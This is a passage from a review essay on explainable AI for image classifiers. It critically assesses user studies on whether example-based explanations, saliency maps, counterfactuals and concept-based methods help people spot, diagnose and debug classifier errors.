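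*Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (Kenny, Ford and colleagues, 2021) reports three user studies with error rates from 3 to 60 per cent. Again, the explanations only made errors seem "less incorrect" and did not improve trust. Kenny's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Artificial Neural Networks With Post-Hoc Explanation-By-Example* (2022), draws the same conclusion. All this work comes from one research group, so it is weaker support than independent replications would be.

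### How an unhelpful explanation can still persuade

These results are compatible with the helpfulness gap, which is the difference between ratings for explanations of errors and explanations of correct outputs. The effect on perceived correctness is a difference between errors shown with and without real neighbours. Someone could rate three 0s beside a misread 6 as less helpful than three 6s beside a neat 6, and still be slightly less sure that the network was wrong than they would be without the 0s.

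Suppose a person thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the misread 6 is an oddly drawn 0. The twin system then shows three 0s with a similar loop, and the person thinks such close matches are twice as likely if the figure is a 0 as if it is not. The odds change from 5:95 to 10:95, so the chance rises to about 9.5 per cent. The explanation has moved this person towards the wrong answer, but the person still rejects the label and can reasonably call the explanation unhelpful.

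Doubling the odds may overstate the evidence the neighbours provide, because the twin system has thousands of handwritten 0s to search and will often find a few that look something like the 6. A person who does not know how the system chose the images may take the resemblance as stronger evidence than it is.

An average can also hide a few people who were completely convinced. For example, 95 out of 100 people might reject the label and rate the explanation 3 for helpfulness, while the other five are persuaded, raise their correctness rating from 1 to 5, and give the explanation a 5. Average helpfulness would then be only 3.1, but average perceived correctness would have risen by 0.20, as it did in the first experiment.

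The digit experiments cannot show how many people behave this way, because the 2020 experiments did not measure helpfulness and Ford and Keane's later ones had no group without relevant examples. In the later experiments, errors seemed less correct to people with FGNS than with nearest neighbours, so the choice of examples does matter.

### Highlighting part of a photograph

Photographs are harder to judge than digits because they often contain several things. *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (Kenny, Delaney and Keane, 2023) tested whether people respond differently when an example-based explanation also marks the part of the image that mattered to the model's prediction. The study used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes.

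Their method uses the network's later layers, which divide a photograph into a coarse grid and represent each cell as a list of numbers. Class activation mapping, a saliency technique, scores how much each cell contributed to the predicted class. The method takes the highest-scoring cell and searches the 50 nearest training images for the cell with the most similar numbers, skipping any cell that scores no more than a fifth of the highest score in its own image. It then draws a box around the matching part of each photograph.

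In the user study, 163 people rated the correctness of the model's classifications of 32 photographs, of which 24 were wrong and 8 were right. Each error came with a training example from the twin system. Kenny and colleagues split the errors into two sets of 12 and showed each group of participants boxes on a different set, so that differences between the pictures would not distort the comparison.

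Kenny and colleagues first report that, with boxes, people rated the errors in set B as more correct than those in set A (1.93 against 1.77, p = 0.03). However, both averages are for pictures with boxes, so the difference may come entirely from the pictures. The researchers note that people gave set B higher ratings in general. They do not report a significant difference between boxes and no boxes across all 24 errors.

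They then looked at the ratings again and found seven ambiguous errors, with average ratings above 2. The four in set B averaged 3.04 with boxes and 2.83 without. In one of them, the network had labelled a photograph of a pot pie decorated with lemons as "lemon". The boxes linked the lemon on the pie to a lemon in the training example.

This is weak evidence that highlighting changes people's judgements. Kenny and colleagues picked out the ambiguous pictures after seeing the ratings, and they report no matching comparison for the three in set A. Their p-value of 0.036 comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the expected direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.07. Everyone saw a training example with every error, so the study does not show whether the examples themselves made errors seem more correct.

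### When an error deserves a higher rating

The pot pie example shows that a higher rating for an error is sometimes justified. ImageNet gives each photograph one official label, and "lemon" is wrong by that standard, but there is a lemon in the picture. Someone who had overlooked it, or had not realised that the network was responding to it, would be right to find the label less absurd after seeing the boxes.

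In another example from the same paper, a network labelled a zebra "fence". The explanation linked the label to the blue background and the grass, which the network had apparently learned to associate with fences. If that explanation made "fence" seem more correct, it would have misled people. Ideally, highlighting would raise the rating for the pie and leave the zebra's low rating unchanged.

Debatable labels are common enough to affect experiments. Nguyen and colleagues examined photographs that the network classified with 40 to 60 per cent confidence. When people shown nearest-neighbour explanations misjudged one of these photographs, its official label was debatable about 63 per cent of the time. One photograph most prominently showed a spider, but its official label was "spider web". Anyone who accepted "spider" for it would have been scored as missing an error.

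The poll by Zhao and colleagues found that some of the official labels in MNIST are doubtful too. The higher ratings in the digit experiments would be harmless if they came from digits that could reasonably be read either way, but more worrying if people had become less sure about a clearly written 6.

Researchers could tell these cases apart by first asking people who know the classes which labels they would accept for each image, without showing them any explanation. They could then test whether explanations raise the ratings of only those labels. Which labels are acceptable also depends on the purpose. A person searching a photo library for lemons may be happy to find the pie, but an engineer checking the network against the official labels needs to know that it missed the main object.

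### Explanations of wrong predictions that people believed

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022), a much larger project, tested how often people believe a wrong prediction when they see its explanation. Its 19 studies, with 950 participants, compared four kinds of explanation using photographs from ImageNet and a collection covering 200 bird species.

Grad-CAM makes heat maps of the image regions that contributed to a prediction. BagNet is a network that adds up evidence from small patches of an image, so a map of that evidence explains its output. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the image with small patches of training images, called prototypes. Only Grad-CAM is post-hoc, since the other three explanations come from the way the network makes its predictions.

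In one task, people saw a photograph and an explanation and judged whether the model's prediction was correct. Kim, Meister and colleagues hid the name of the predicted class so that people would rely on the explanation rather than on what they already knew.

| Photographs and method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| Birds, BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
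| Birds, ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| Birds, ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet, BagNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

On average, people believed about 60 per cent of the wrong predictions. Kim, Meister and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, a tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. But the task had no comparison group without explanations, and such a group would have had no basis for judging the predictions because the class names were hidden. Some people may say "correct" when they are unsure, so these figures do not show that the explanations made errors more believable.

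The difference between the two columns is more informative, because a general tendency to say "correct" would raise both. People believed correct predictions more often than incorrect ones, by 1.6 to 19.6 percentage points depending on the method. The explanations therefore contained some information about correctness, but in several cases very little. With about 50 people in each study, the smallest differences could easily be due to chance.

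In a second task, people saw explanations for four possible classes and chose the one they thought was correct, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. With Grad-CAM maps for birds, people chose correctly 71.2 per cent of the time when the network was right but only 26.4 per cent of the time when it was wrong. They did better when asked which class the network had chosen, identifying 53.6 per cent of its wrong predictions. When the network was wrong, the heat maps therefore helped people identify its prediction but gave them almost no help in identifying the bird.

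People still valued the explanations. On average, they wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before choosing it for a low-risk use, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk one. They rated their understanding of the method at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, and at 3.5 after seeing their scores. Several said they had done worse than they expected.

### Neighbours that expose some errors and hide others

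Nguyen and colleagues' experiment is a better test of whether explanations help people catch errors, because one group saw no explanations. The 320 participants each judged 30 photographs, after practice questions with feedback. Besides nearest neighbours, the researchers tested three kinds of heat map. Two, Grad-CAM and extremal perturbation, marked regions that influenced the network's output. The third came from a separate program that finds the main object in a picture without using the classifier.

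The table gives the share of errors people caught in ordinary photographs and excludes photographs the researchers altered to fool the network.

| What people saw besides the label and confidence | ImageNet errors caught | Dog-breed errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.8% | 41.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 59.4% | 39.5% |
| Extremal perturbation | 60.3% | 32.5% |
| Map of the main object | 60.4% | 46.2% |
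| Nearest neighbours | 63.3% | 33.0% |

Nearest neighbours helped most with ImageNet, but only by 2.5 points over no explanation. The benefit was mainly for errors where the network's confidence was below 30 per cent, of which people caught 88.6 per cent with neighbours and 78.6 per cent without. When the network's confidence was between 40 and 60 per cent, people with neighbours did slightly worse (55.0 against 59.2 per cent), and when it was above 80 per cent the two groups were about equal. Nguyen and colleagues collected only about 100 judgements for each figure, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

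Neighbours are most useful when the wrong class looks different from the right one. When the network labelled a bee eater as a lorikeet, the neighbours showed birds with a blue and orange pattern that the bee eater lacked, which exposed the error. But when it labelled an Eskimo dog as a malamute, the neighbours were dogs that most people could not tell apart from the one in the photograph, which made the error more convincing.

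Before each question, everyone, including the group without explanations, saw a definition of the predicted class and three training images that the network had classified correctly with high confidence. Nearest neighbours were added to these clearer examples, which may be one reason they helped so little with ImageNet. This also means that people judging dogs caught fewer errors when they saw both close matches and clear examples than with the clear examples alone, which is consistent with the result for FGNS.

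Overall accuracy can hide this problem. Nguyen and colleagues had included equal numbers of correct and wrong outputs among the ordinary photographs, so they estimated how accurate people would be if each kind of photograph were as common as in the original collection. For dogs, the estimate was 82.9 per cent with neighbours and 76.5 per cent without. Neighbours appear better because the network is usually right and they encourage people to agree with it. Yet the same figures imply that people would catch only about 29 per cent of its errors with neighbours, compared with 37 per cent without. Whether to show neighbours therefore depends on whether the goal is to find errors or to get the most correct verdicts.

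### Explanations that look wrong

People caught the most errors on dog images when they saw the map of the main object, although it contained no information about the classifier. The map often highlighted the whole dog or something irrelevant. According to Nguyen and colleagues, people rejected the classifier's labels because the maps looked poor. This also made them reject more correct labels, so the maps did not help them tell correct labels from wrong ones.

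*The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found a similar reaction in a study using pictures of cats and dogs. Sixty participants watched a simulated classifier label 40 pictures with either 95 or 70 per cent accuracy. Some saw highlights on features such as eyes and ears, some saw highlights on the background or on plain patches of fur, and some saw no highlights. They then predicted whether the classifier would label each of 50 new pictures correctly.

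People who had seen the senseless highlights expected significantly more mistakes than people who had seen sensible highlights or none, although the classifier's accuracy was the same for all three groups. Sensible highlights did not raise people's estimates of its accuracy compared with no highlights. Nourani and colleagues point out that a senseless-looking highlight may still be faithful, since a classifier could be using the grass in the background to make its prediction.

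A newer experiment suggests that consistent examples can mislead even people who know the subject. In *Imperfections of XAI*, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) asked 136 people to identify 12 birds, first alone and then with an AI's prediction and an explanation. The explanation was either a written description or three similar photographs. Sometimes all three photographs showed the species the AI had predicted, and sometimes at least two showed other species. Participants were not told which species these photographs showed.

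When experts had identified the bird correctly and the AI then gave a wrong answer, they kept their own answer 57 per cent of the time if the photographs did not match the AI's prediction, but only 29 per cent of the time if they did. Written descriptions did not have this effect. Spitzer and colleagues call the matching photographs "correct" explanations because they show the predicted species. By that definition, the three 0s beside a misread 6 are also a correct explanation, and this experiment suggests why they could be persuasive.

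The matching and mismatched photographs went with different birds, which weakens the comparison. When a bird closely resembles the wrong species, a search is more likely to return three photographs of that species, and experts are more likely to doubt their own answer. The mismatched photographs sometimes showed the bird's true species, which could have helped experts keep their answer. Showing both kinds of explanation with the same birds would separate these possibilities. Adding a group that saw only the AI's prediction would show whether matching photographs made people more likely to accept errors or mismatched ones made them less likely to.

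In the 2026 experiment with language models, people accepted more wrong answers with one-sided explanations than with two-sided ones, so one-sided evidence seems to be persuasive there too. Baer and colleagues' 2026 experiment with inaccurate heat maps could not test whether such maps make a wrong output more believable, because their simulated classifier was always right.

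## Finding out why a prediction went wrong

FGNS helped people notice that a label was wrong, but Ford and Keane did not design it to show why the network assigned that label. Some researchers have therefore designed explanations specifically for errors, and others have tested whether people can use explanations to find a fault in a model.

### Maps of where a model is likely to fail

*Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (Ray, Cogswell and colleagues, 2021) uses a system that answers questions about pictures. In the paper's example, the picture shows a dump truck, the question is "What kind of truck is this?", and the system answers "pickup". The attention map, a kind of saliency map that shows which parts of the picture the network weighted most heavily, marks the truck. That is the right place to look, so the map gives no sign of a mistake.

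To find out how common this was, the researchers compared each attention map with a record of where people had looked when answering the same question. They defined the map's relevance as the rank correlation between the two, which is 1 if both rank the parts of the picture in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Average relevance was 0.32 when the system was right and 0.31 when it was wrong. People nevertheless predicted a right answer more often when the map marked a sensible region. Their predictions were correct 56.9 per cent of the time with the maps and 57.2 per cent without them, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

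Ray and colleagues' alternative, the error map, comes from a second network that learns to predict when the first will fail. The second network receives the features of the picture and the question, the first network's attention weights, and its scores for the possible answers, and outputs a probability of failure. The error map is a Grad-CAM heat map for that output. In the example, it marks the truck. A viewer who sees both maps can infer that the system attended to the right part of the picture but may have misinterpreted it.

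The researchers also devised a score for comparing maps without running a new user study each time:

Helpfulness of an attention map = z(relevance when right, relevance when wrong)

Helpfulness of an error map = −z(relevance when right, relevance when wrong)

Here z is the average relevance for right answers minus the average for wrong ones, divided by the standard error of that difference. An ordinary attention map scores well if it marks relevant regions mainly when the system is right. An error map should do so mainly when the system is wrong, so the minus sign reverses its score. The ordinary attention maps scored 0.4. The error maps had an average relevance of 0.21 for right answers and 0.28 for wrong ones, and scored 4.93.

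Standard errors shrink as samples grow, so the same difference in relevance would score about twice as high with four times as many pictures. A high score therefore does not mean a person could see the difference in a single picture.

Ray and colleagues designed this "helpfulness" score to predict how accurately people judge whether the system is right. It does not depend on how helpful anyone found the maps, so it is also not a helpfulness rating. They report a correlation above 0.97 between the score and people's accuracy, but they calculated it from averages over sets of pictures that they had chosen to differ in that accuracy. Such averages can correlate very strongly even if the score is a poor guide to any one map.

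In the user study, people predicted whether the system would answer correctly. One of the two improved attention maps scored as the most helpful of the network's own maps, and the other came from training the second network to imitate where people look.

| What people saw | Correct when the system was right | Correct when it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 64.0% | 49.3% | 57.2% |
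| Ordinary attention map | 63.2% | 49.6% | 56.9% |
| Best-scoring attention map and error map | 59.5% | 60.4% | 60.0% |
| Human-like attention map and error map | 65.2% | 55.1% | 60.1% |

People who saw the best-scoring attention map and an error map predicted 11 percentage points more of the failures than people without explanations, but they also doubted more of the correct answers. The human-like map with an error map gave a smaller gain on failures and no loss on correct answers. Ray and colleagues describe the improvement as 30 per cent, although overall accuracy rose by only about three percentage points. The groups judged different numbers of pictures, so some of the differences may come from the pictures. Nobody saw an improved attention map without an error map, so the study cannot separate their effects.

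It is also unclear whether an error map is better than a plain warning. The second network predicted failures with about 70 per cent accuracy, while people who saw its maps reached 60 per cent. People would probably have done better by following the network's prediction than by studying the map, but no group saw the prediction alone. Ray and colleagues also tried an artificial map that marked the centre of the picture when the second network expected success and random places when it expected failure. People could learn from this map only whether the network expected a failure, but it scored 14.51, about three times as much as the error map.

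Knowing where an error may lie helps people diagnose it only slightly more than a warning does. The error map suggests that the problem involves the truck, but it does not show whether the cause was poor light, an odd angle or a resemblance to another vehicle, and nothing in it refers to dump trucks. The map also marks what the second network used to predict that the first would fail, which may differ from whatever misled the first. Ray and colleagues state that they aimed for helpfulness, not faithfulness.

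### Comparing the wrong class with the right one

The three 0s beside the misread 6 show only why the network predicted 0. A diagnosis also has to cover which features of a 6 the network did not detect or weighted too little.

Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, tested whether saliency maps help people work out which wrong label an algorithm gave an image. They showed online workers a photograph and its correct label, told them an algorithm had misidentified it, and asked them to choose the algorithm's label from five options. Some workers also saw five saliency maps made with three methods. In the first experiment, people chose correctly 81 per cent of the time without maps and 73 per cent with them. In the second, which used new photographs and kept the two groups of workers separate, the figures were 73 and 63 per cent.

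Shen and Huang also sorted the photographs by what seemed to have caused the error. The table gives the results of the second experiment.

| Apparent cause of the error | Photographs | Correct without maps | Correct with maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the object looks like another class | 44 | 52% | 57% |
| The model chose another object in the picture | 20 | 71% | 74% |
| The whole object looks like another class | 112 | 84% | 66% |
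| The background suggests another class | 18 | 59% | 41% |
| The official label is probably wrong | 6 | 77% | 67% |

The maps did the most harm when two classes looked alike or the background suggested another class. The small gains in the first two rows were not significant, but they make sense because a saliency map can direct attention to one part of a picture. However, the map cannot show which class that part resembles. In one photograph, the network seems to have mistaken the dome of a restaurant for the canopy of a rickshaw, and someone looking at a highlighted dome might never think of a rickshaw.

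The task was also easier without maps than it would be in practice. Shen and Huang drew the four wrong options at random from ImageNet's 1,000 labels, so the network's label was probably often the only one that resembled the picture. People could find it by eye, and five unfamiliar maps may have distracted them. If all the options had resembled the picture, the maps might have helped more.

A counterfactual explanation can cover both the predicted class and the correct one. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* examined the counterfactual explanations that people make. The researchers gave 42 computer science students 50 images of digits that a network had misclassified, and told them both labels, for example that a 5 had been read as a 3. The students edited each image by adding or erasing pixels "to help the program correctly label the image". Half of the students had to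 make the smallest changes possible. In a pilot study, five more students edited 30 misclassified doodles of bicycles, giraffes, helicopters, mushrooms and pizzas.

Four computer methods produced counterfactuals for the same images. Min-Edit looks for the smallest change that alters the output. CEM-PN and VLK also try to keep the result realistic, and Revise uses a model that generates new images. The researchers measured the size of each edit by summing the absolute pixel changes and, separately, the squared pixel changes. For digits, people changed the images significantly more than Min-Edit, CEM-PN and VLK did on both measures. Revise made larger changes than people did on the absolute measure but did not differ reliably from them on the squared one. Students told to make the smallest possible changes edited less than the others but still more than most of the methods.

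People generally turned a bad example into a good one. When the network labelled a doodle of a helicopter as a mushroom, they added rotor blades, while the automated methods made almost invisible changes to a few pixels. The researchers ran the network many times on the edited images with random units switched off and averaged its confidence in the intended class. For digits, the average was 0.94 for the human edits and between 0.33 and 0.66 for the machine edits. The human edits were also closer than the machine edits to prototypes of the right class, as measured inside the network.

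One test separated people from machines less clearly. It trained a simple classifier on only the edited digits and expressed the classifier's accuracy as a percentage of that achieved with real prototypes. Human edits scored 50.1% and VLK's scored 49.3%. The researchers also compared each machine image with the average of all the human edits rather than with individual edits. Averaging cannot make the edits look larger than they typically were, so it does not undermine the finding about size. However, an average of 42 drawings may look more typical of a digit than any single drawing, which could exaggerate how close people came to a prototype.

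These edits are also hard to treat as diagnoses, because the students knew the right answer but nothing about how the network worked, and drawing a clearer 5 would probably correct the label whatever caused the error. A tiny change that flips the output may reveal more about the network's weak point, even if the change is hard to see. The paper also concludes that people prefer counterfactuals based on prototypes, but it measured what the students drew, not which explanations they preferred to receive.

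A newer method avoids some of this difficulty by changing the image gradually. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) alters a misclassified image from the predicted class towards the true one and records how the model's confidence changes. In one case, a classifier had labelled a 4 as a 9. Confidence in 4 rose sharply as the top of the digit bent upwards, so the viewer can see which stroke mattered. In another, the classifier had labelled a checked coat as a shirt, and many of the shirt images had checks. After the method removed the checks, the image was correctly classified as a coat. These examples identify the right class and a feature that may have misled the model. But the method needs the true label, so it can only explain an error that somebody has already found.

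### The feature that misled the model

Pixels and regions are awkward units for explaining an error, because the same patch of a photograph can matter for its colour, its texture or the object in it. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2021) describes a method that expresses the cause in words instead. If a network labels a zebra as an African hunting dog, the method might report that more "stripes" or less "polka dots" would have corrected the label.

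The method starts with a library of 170 concepts, including objects, settings, textures and image qualities such as blur. For each concept, it takes 100 pictures with the concept and 100 without and finds the direction in the network's internal representation that best separates them. It drops any concept it cannot detect with at least 70 per cent accuracy, which leaves 168. To add stripes to the zebra, it moves the network's representation of the photograph in the stripes direction, without altering the photograph itself.

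It then searches for a small set of changes that corrects the error, by minimising

L(w) = −log p + 0.1 × Σᵢ|wᵢ| + 0.01 × √(Σᵢwᵢ²)

Each wᵢ is the amount of concept i that the method adds, or removes if wᵢ is negative. One unit is the largest amount found in the pictures used to learn the concept. The network's confidence in the true class after the changes is p, so the first term falls as p rises. The other terms penalise large changes and changes to many concepts. The method cannot add a concept that is already present or remove one that is absent.

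Suppose the network gives "zebra" a confidence of 0.2, so L is 1.61 before any change. Adding 0.5 units of stripes raises the confidence to 0.8, and L falls to 0.22 + 0.05 + 0.005, or about 0.28. Adding 0.5 units of grass as well raises the confidence only to 0.82. The first term falls to 0.20, but the total penalty rises to 0.107, so L is about 0.31. This is higher than with stripes alone, so the method reports only stripes.

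Abid and colleagues tested the method on networks with planted faults. In each of 20 scenarios, they trained a network to recognise five kinds of animal from pictures in which one kind always appeared with the same object or setting, such as dogs with snow. Such a network would tend to misclassify dogs without snow. They report that the method needed only one misclassified picture to identify the planted pattern as the cause.

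A real fault may be harder to find, because its cause may not be in the library. Even when changing a feature corrects an error, that feature may not have caused it. For instance, adding stripes could outweigh a misleading background, and the method might then report faint stripes as the cause even though the background caused the error. Testing the network on the same zebra against different backgrounds would help show whether the background was the cause.

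More recent methods also try to identify misleading features. In *EXP-CAM* (2025), a network labelled a wooden toilet seat a paint brush, and the explanation showed that it had relied almost entirely on a decorative print on the seat. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) describes a jay that a network labelled a little blue heron. Other methods gave phrases like "bird in motion", which fit the photograph but do not explain the error. The new method gave "wetland habitat", and most herons in the training data appear in wetlands. On 100 misclassified images per model, its explanations matched the models' behaviour better than the other methods' did.

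Some errors occur because the model fails to find something, and a saliency map can hardly show what the model missed. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in a photograph. For each photograph, participants studied 12 similar ones with the network's outputs, and half of them also saw saliency maps for these examples. The maps raised accuracy from 55.1 to 60.7 per cent. But when the network had missed an animal, the map usually marked almost nothing. It marks only the evidence the network found, so it can't show why the network ignored a horse's head that a person can plainly see.

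Across all groups, people correctly predicted 79.4 per cent of the cases where the network rightly detected an animal, but only 46.9 per cent of its false detections and 36.7 per cent of its misses. (The paper's conclusion gives 49.2 and 43.8 per cent for these errors, both still below chance.) Participants expected the network to be right 67.3 per cent of the time, but it was right on only 42.9 per cent of these photographs, so overconfidence in the network probably explains much of the result.

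The maps also changed what people looked for. When people with maps listed the features they thought the network used, 83.9 per cent of those features were things a map can mark, such as ears or legs, compared with 54.6 per cent for people without maps. People with maps paid less attention to general properties such as background and lighting. If poor lighting had caused an error, the maps could have led them away from the cause.

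### Faults in the input, the label and the training data

Someone who knows which feature misled the network still doesn't know what to fix. The writer of the misread 6 may have drawn it badly, in which case the network needs no repair. The official label may be wrong and the network's prediction correct. Or the training data may contain unusual 0s, or too few 6s of this shape, so the network will repeat the error with other digits.

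Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested saliency methods on several kinds of fault. To plant a misleading pattern in the training data, they put every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network trained on these images classified the backgrounds alone with 97 per cent accuracy, and the saliency maps correctly marked the backgrounds.

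The maps were much less useful for finding wrong labels. The researchers swapped the labels of 10 per cent of the training images, then compared each image's map from a network trained with its correct label to its map from one trained with the wrong label. The two maps scored between 0.73 and 0.99, depending on the method, on an index of visual similarity where identical pictures score 1. A person looking at the map for a picture of a bird could therefore hardly tell that the network had learned to call it a dog.

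Explanations that refer to the training data are better suited to this problem. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes an experiment by Koh and Liang, who also swapped 10 per cent of the training labels. To help find the swapped labels, they used influence functions, which estimate how much each training item affected an output. The method in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) also marks the influential part of each training image. When a network labelled a sheep as a dog, the most harmful training images were a dalmatian that looked like the sheep and a picture of both a dog and a sheep, in which the method marked the dog. An engineer could respond by checking that picture's label or adding more pictures of sheep.

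The twin system's neighbours also come from the training data, but the system selects them for similarity, not influence. A 0 may resemble the misread 6 without having affected how the network classifies it. The neighbours could still reveal a labelling mistake if one of the three images labelled "0" were actually a 6.

### Whether people can find a flaw

These methods can mark a fault in a picture, but someone still has to notice it and understand what it means. Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a program that identifies dog breeds. Participants saw photographs, the program's labels and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend selling the program. The median ratings were 3 or 4 for a sound program, depending on the type of map, and 1 or 2 for a program trained on wrong labels. But participants said they had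 relied on the visibly wrong labels the program gave the photographs, not on the maps.

The maps mattered more when the program relied on the background. Most participants noticed that the maps did not mark the part of the image they expected. Even so, median ratings were 2 or 3, and some people recommended the program. They may have found it hard to reject a program whose labels looked right.

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) repeated the test for wrong training labels with a computer program in place of the participants. The program could detect the fault from the model's predictions alone, but with saliency maps it was right only 50 to 65 per cent of the time. The participants were therefore sensible to ignore the maps for this kind of fault.

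A later experiment examined whether it helps to know what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image. An explanation can't highlight the tag if the X-ray doesn't have one, so the engineer has to think of testing an X-ray that does.

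In the user study, 200 people again judged models that identify dog breeds, and the researchers warned some participants about possible misleading patterns. The explanations were saliency maps made with SmoothGrad, influential training images, or TCAV, which measures how much a model's output depends on a concept defined in advance. The table shows participants' median answer when asked if they would recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

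| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for people without a warning, because none led them to reject the flawed model. This is a strict standard, since people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the flawed model a median rating one point lower than the sound one, while people who saw no explanation gave both the same median rating. Those two explanations seem to have raised some doubt without showing people what was wrong. Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the flawed model.

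Saliency maps can also raise false alarms. In the researchers' computational tests, the maps often marked a tag or pattern that the model did not rely on. An engineer who suspected the tag might take such a map as confirmation and try to repair a fault that did not exist. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc explanations may detect unknown patterns after all, but its evidence comes from computational comparisons, and a difference that a program can measure may be too subtle for a person to notice.

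Expertise in machine learning does not guarantee success either. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) showed people with machine learning experience two models that were supposed to detect buses and trains. One had learned from correct labels. The other had learned from data in which the positive examples were cars, vans and trucks, so it was really a car detector. After seeing 32 examples, participants answered 15 questions about which model they would choose. Some saw real saliency maps, and others saw an artificial "oracle" map designed to reveal the answer.

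People without maps answered 67.8 per cent of the questions correctly, and people who saw the oracle map throughout answered 75.6 per cent correctly. With SmoothGrad maps, scores ranged from 80.0 per cent for people who saw the maps only with the examples to 48.9 per cent for people who also saw them with the questions. After correction for multiple comparisons, no group differed significantly from the group without maps. But the published percentages imply only six people per group, so the study could have missed even a large benefit or harm.

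Participants' written comments about the models are more informative about diagnosis. Judging by the percentages, 5 of the 12 people with the oracle map mentioned that one model responded to cars, compared with 1 of 6 without maps and 3 of 24 with real maps. In a second task, participants had to say whether a model's output would change after the researchers blurred part of the picture. Five of the 6 people without maps noticed that negative outputs stayed the same, but only 3 of the 24 with real maps did. These numbers are very small, but they suggest that a map can draw attention to one fault and distract from a simpler pattern.

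Some of the evidence from practitioners is more encouraging. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review, summarises two studies by Sun and colleagues. In one, saliency maps helped people detect bias, but people found the maps laborious and were unsure what they meant or what to do about them. In the other, the maps helped people make models less dependent on context.

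### Recognising that a feature should not matter

People may not recognize a fault even when an explanation shows it. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, showed 59 people photographs of trespassers near railway tracks. A simulated AI classified each scene as dangerous or not, and the explanation was five other photographs that supposedly activated the AI in the same way. If all five showed people close to the tracks, the AI had presumably used distance, whereas if all five had the same background, it had presumably used the background, which was irrelevant to the danger.

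Participants rated how well the AI had done its job on a scale from 0 to 100. They gave higher ratings when the five photographs matched the original in a relevant feature. The average was 60.1 when the distance from the tracks matched and 48.5 when it varied, compared with 58.4 and 50.2 for the direction the person faced, and 57.4 and 51.2 for the person's action. Ratings for matching and varied backgrounds did not differ significantly (55.0 and 53.6), although a participant looking for flaws should have preferred varied backgrounds.

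For 40 of the 59 people, the average ratings for matching and varied backgrounds were less than 5 points apart, so the overall result does not mainly reflect opposite preferences cancelling out. Of the other 19, 14 preferred matching backgrounds and 5 preferred varied ones. When the photographs varied in distance, participants as a group rated matching backgrounds significantly higher. They seem to have rewarded the AI for getting at least something to match. They did so even though a video had told them beforehand that explanatory photographs can be too similar, and that this raises doubts about whether the AI will cope with new images.

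Müller and Klausing suggest that people answered an easier question than the one they were asked. Participants may have judged whether the photographs matched in the features they considered important themselves, instead of working out which features the AI had used. They ignored the background because it did not matter to them. Helpfulness ratings could go wrong in the same way if people judge whether the neighbours look like the digit, rather than what they can learn about the network from the neighbours.

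But participants were not asked to name the features the AI relied on. Some may have noticed the repeated background and considered it harmless, since the AI's decisions could still be right. They were also novices, and a railway safety expert might have been more critical. On the other hand, the backgrounds repeated exactly, which made the flaw easier to see than usual. A real model might rely on sunny weather or rural scenery, and the photographs would then share no obvious background.

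### Testing a diagnosis on new cases

A single error is rarely enough to identify the cause. If a network misses a stop sign on a snowy street, the cause could be the snow, the angle, or a branch in front of the sign. A group of similar errors makes it easier to see what they share. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) studied algorithms that collect such groups automatically. Unlike most researchers, they checked whether people's diagnoses were right.

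Fifteen participants looked at groups of photographs in which a model had often failed to detect an object, and described where they thought it performed badly. The researchers then found up to 40 new photographs that fitted each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. A description counted as correct if this accuracy was below the model's overall accuracy for that kind of object by more than a set margin, such as 20 percentage points. If a model detected 70 per cent of all stop signs but only 33 per cent of those in snow, the gap would be 37 points and "snow" would count as correct.

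People were more likely to make a correct diagnosis from the algorithms' groups than from a random selection of errors, but different people often made different diagnoses from the same group. The number of photographs in a group that fitted a person's description was not significantly associated with whether the diagnosis was correct. For example, a group might consist almost entirely of signs in snow even though the model detects most other signs in snow. Earlier evaluations had often treated this kind of similarity within a group as evidence that the group was useful.

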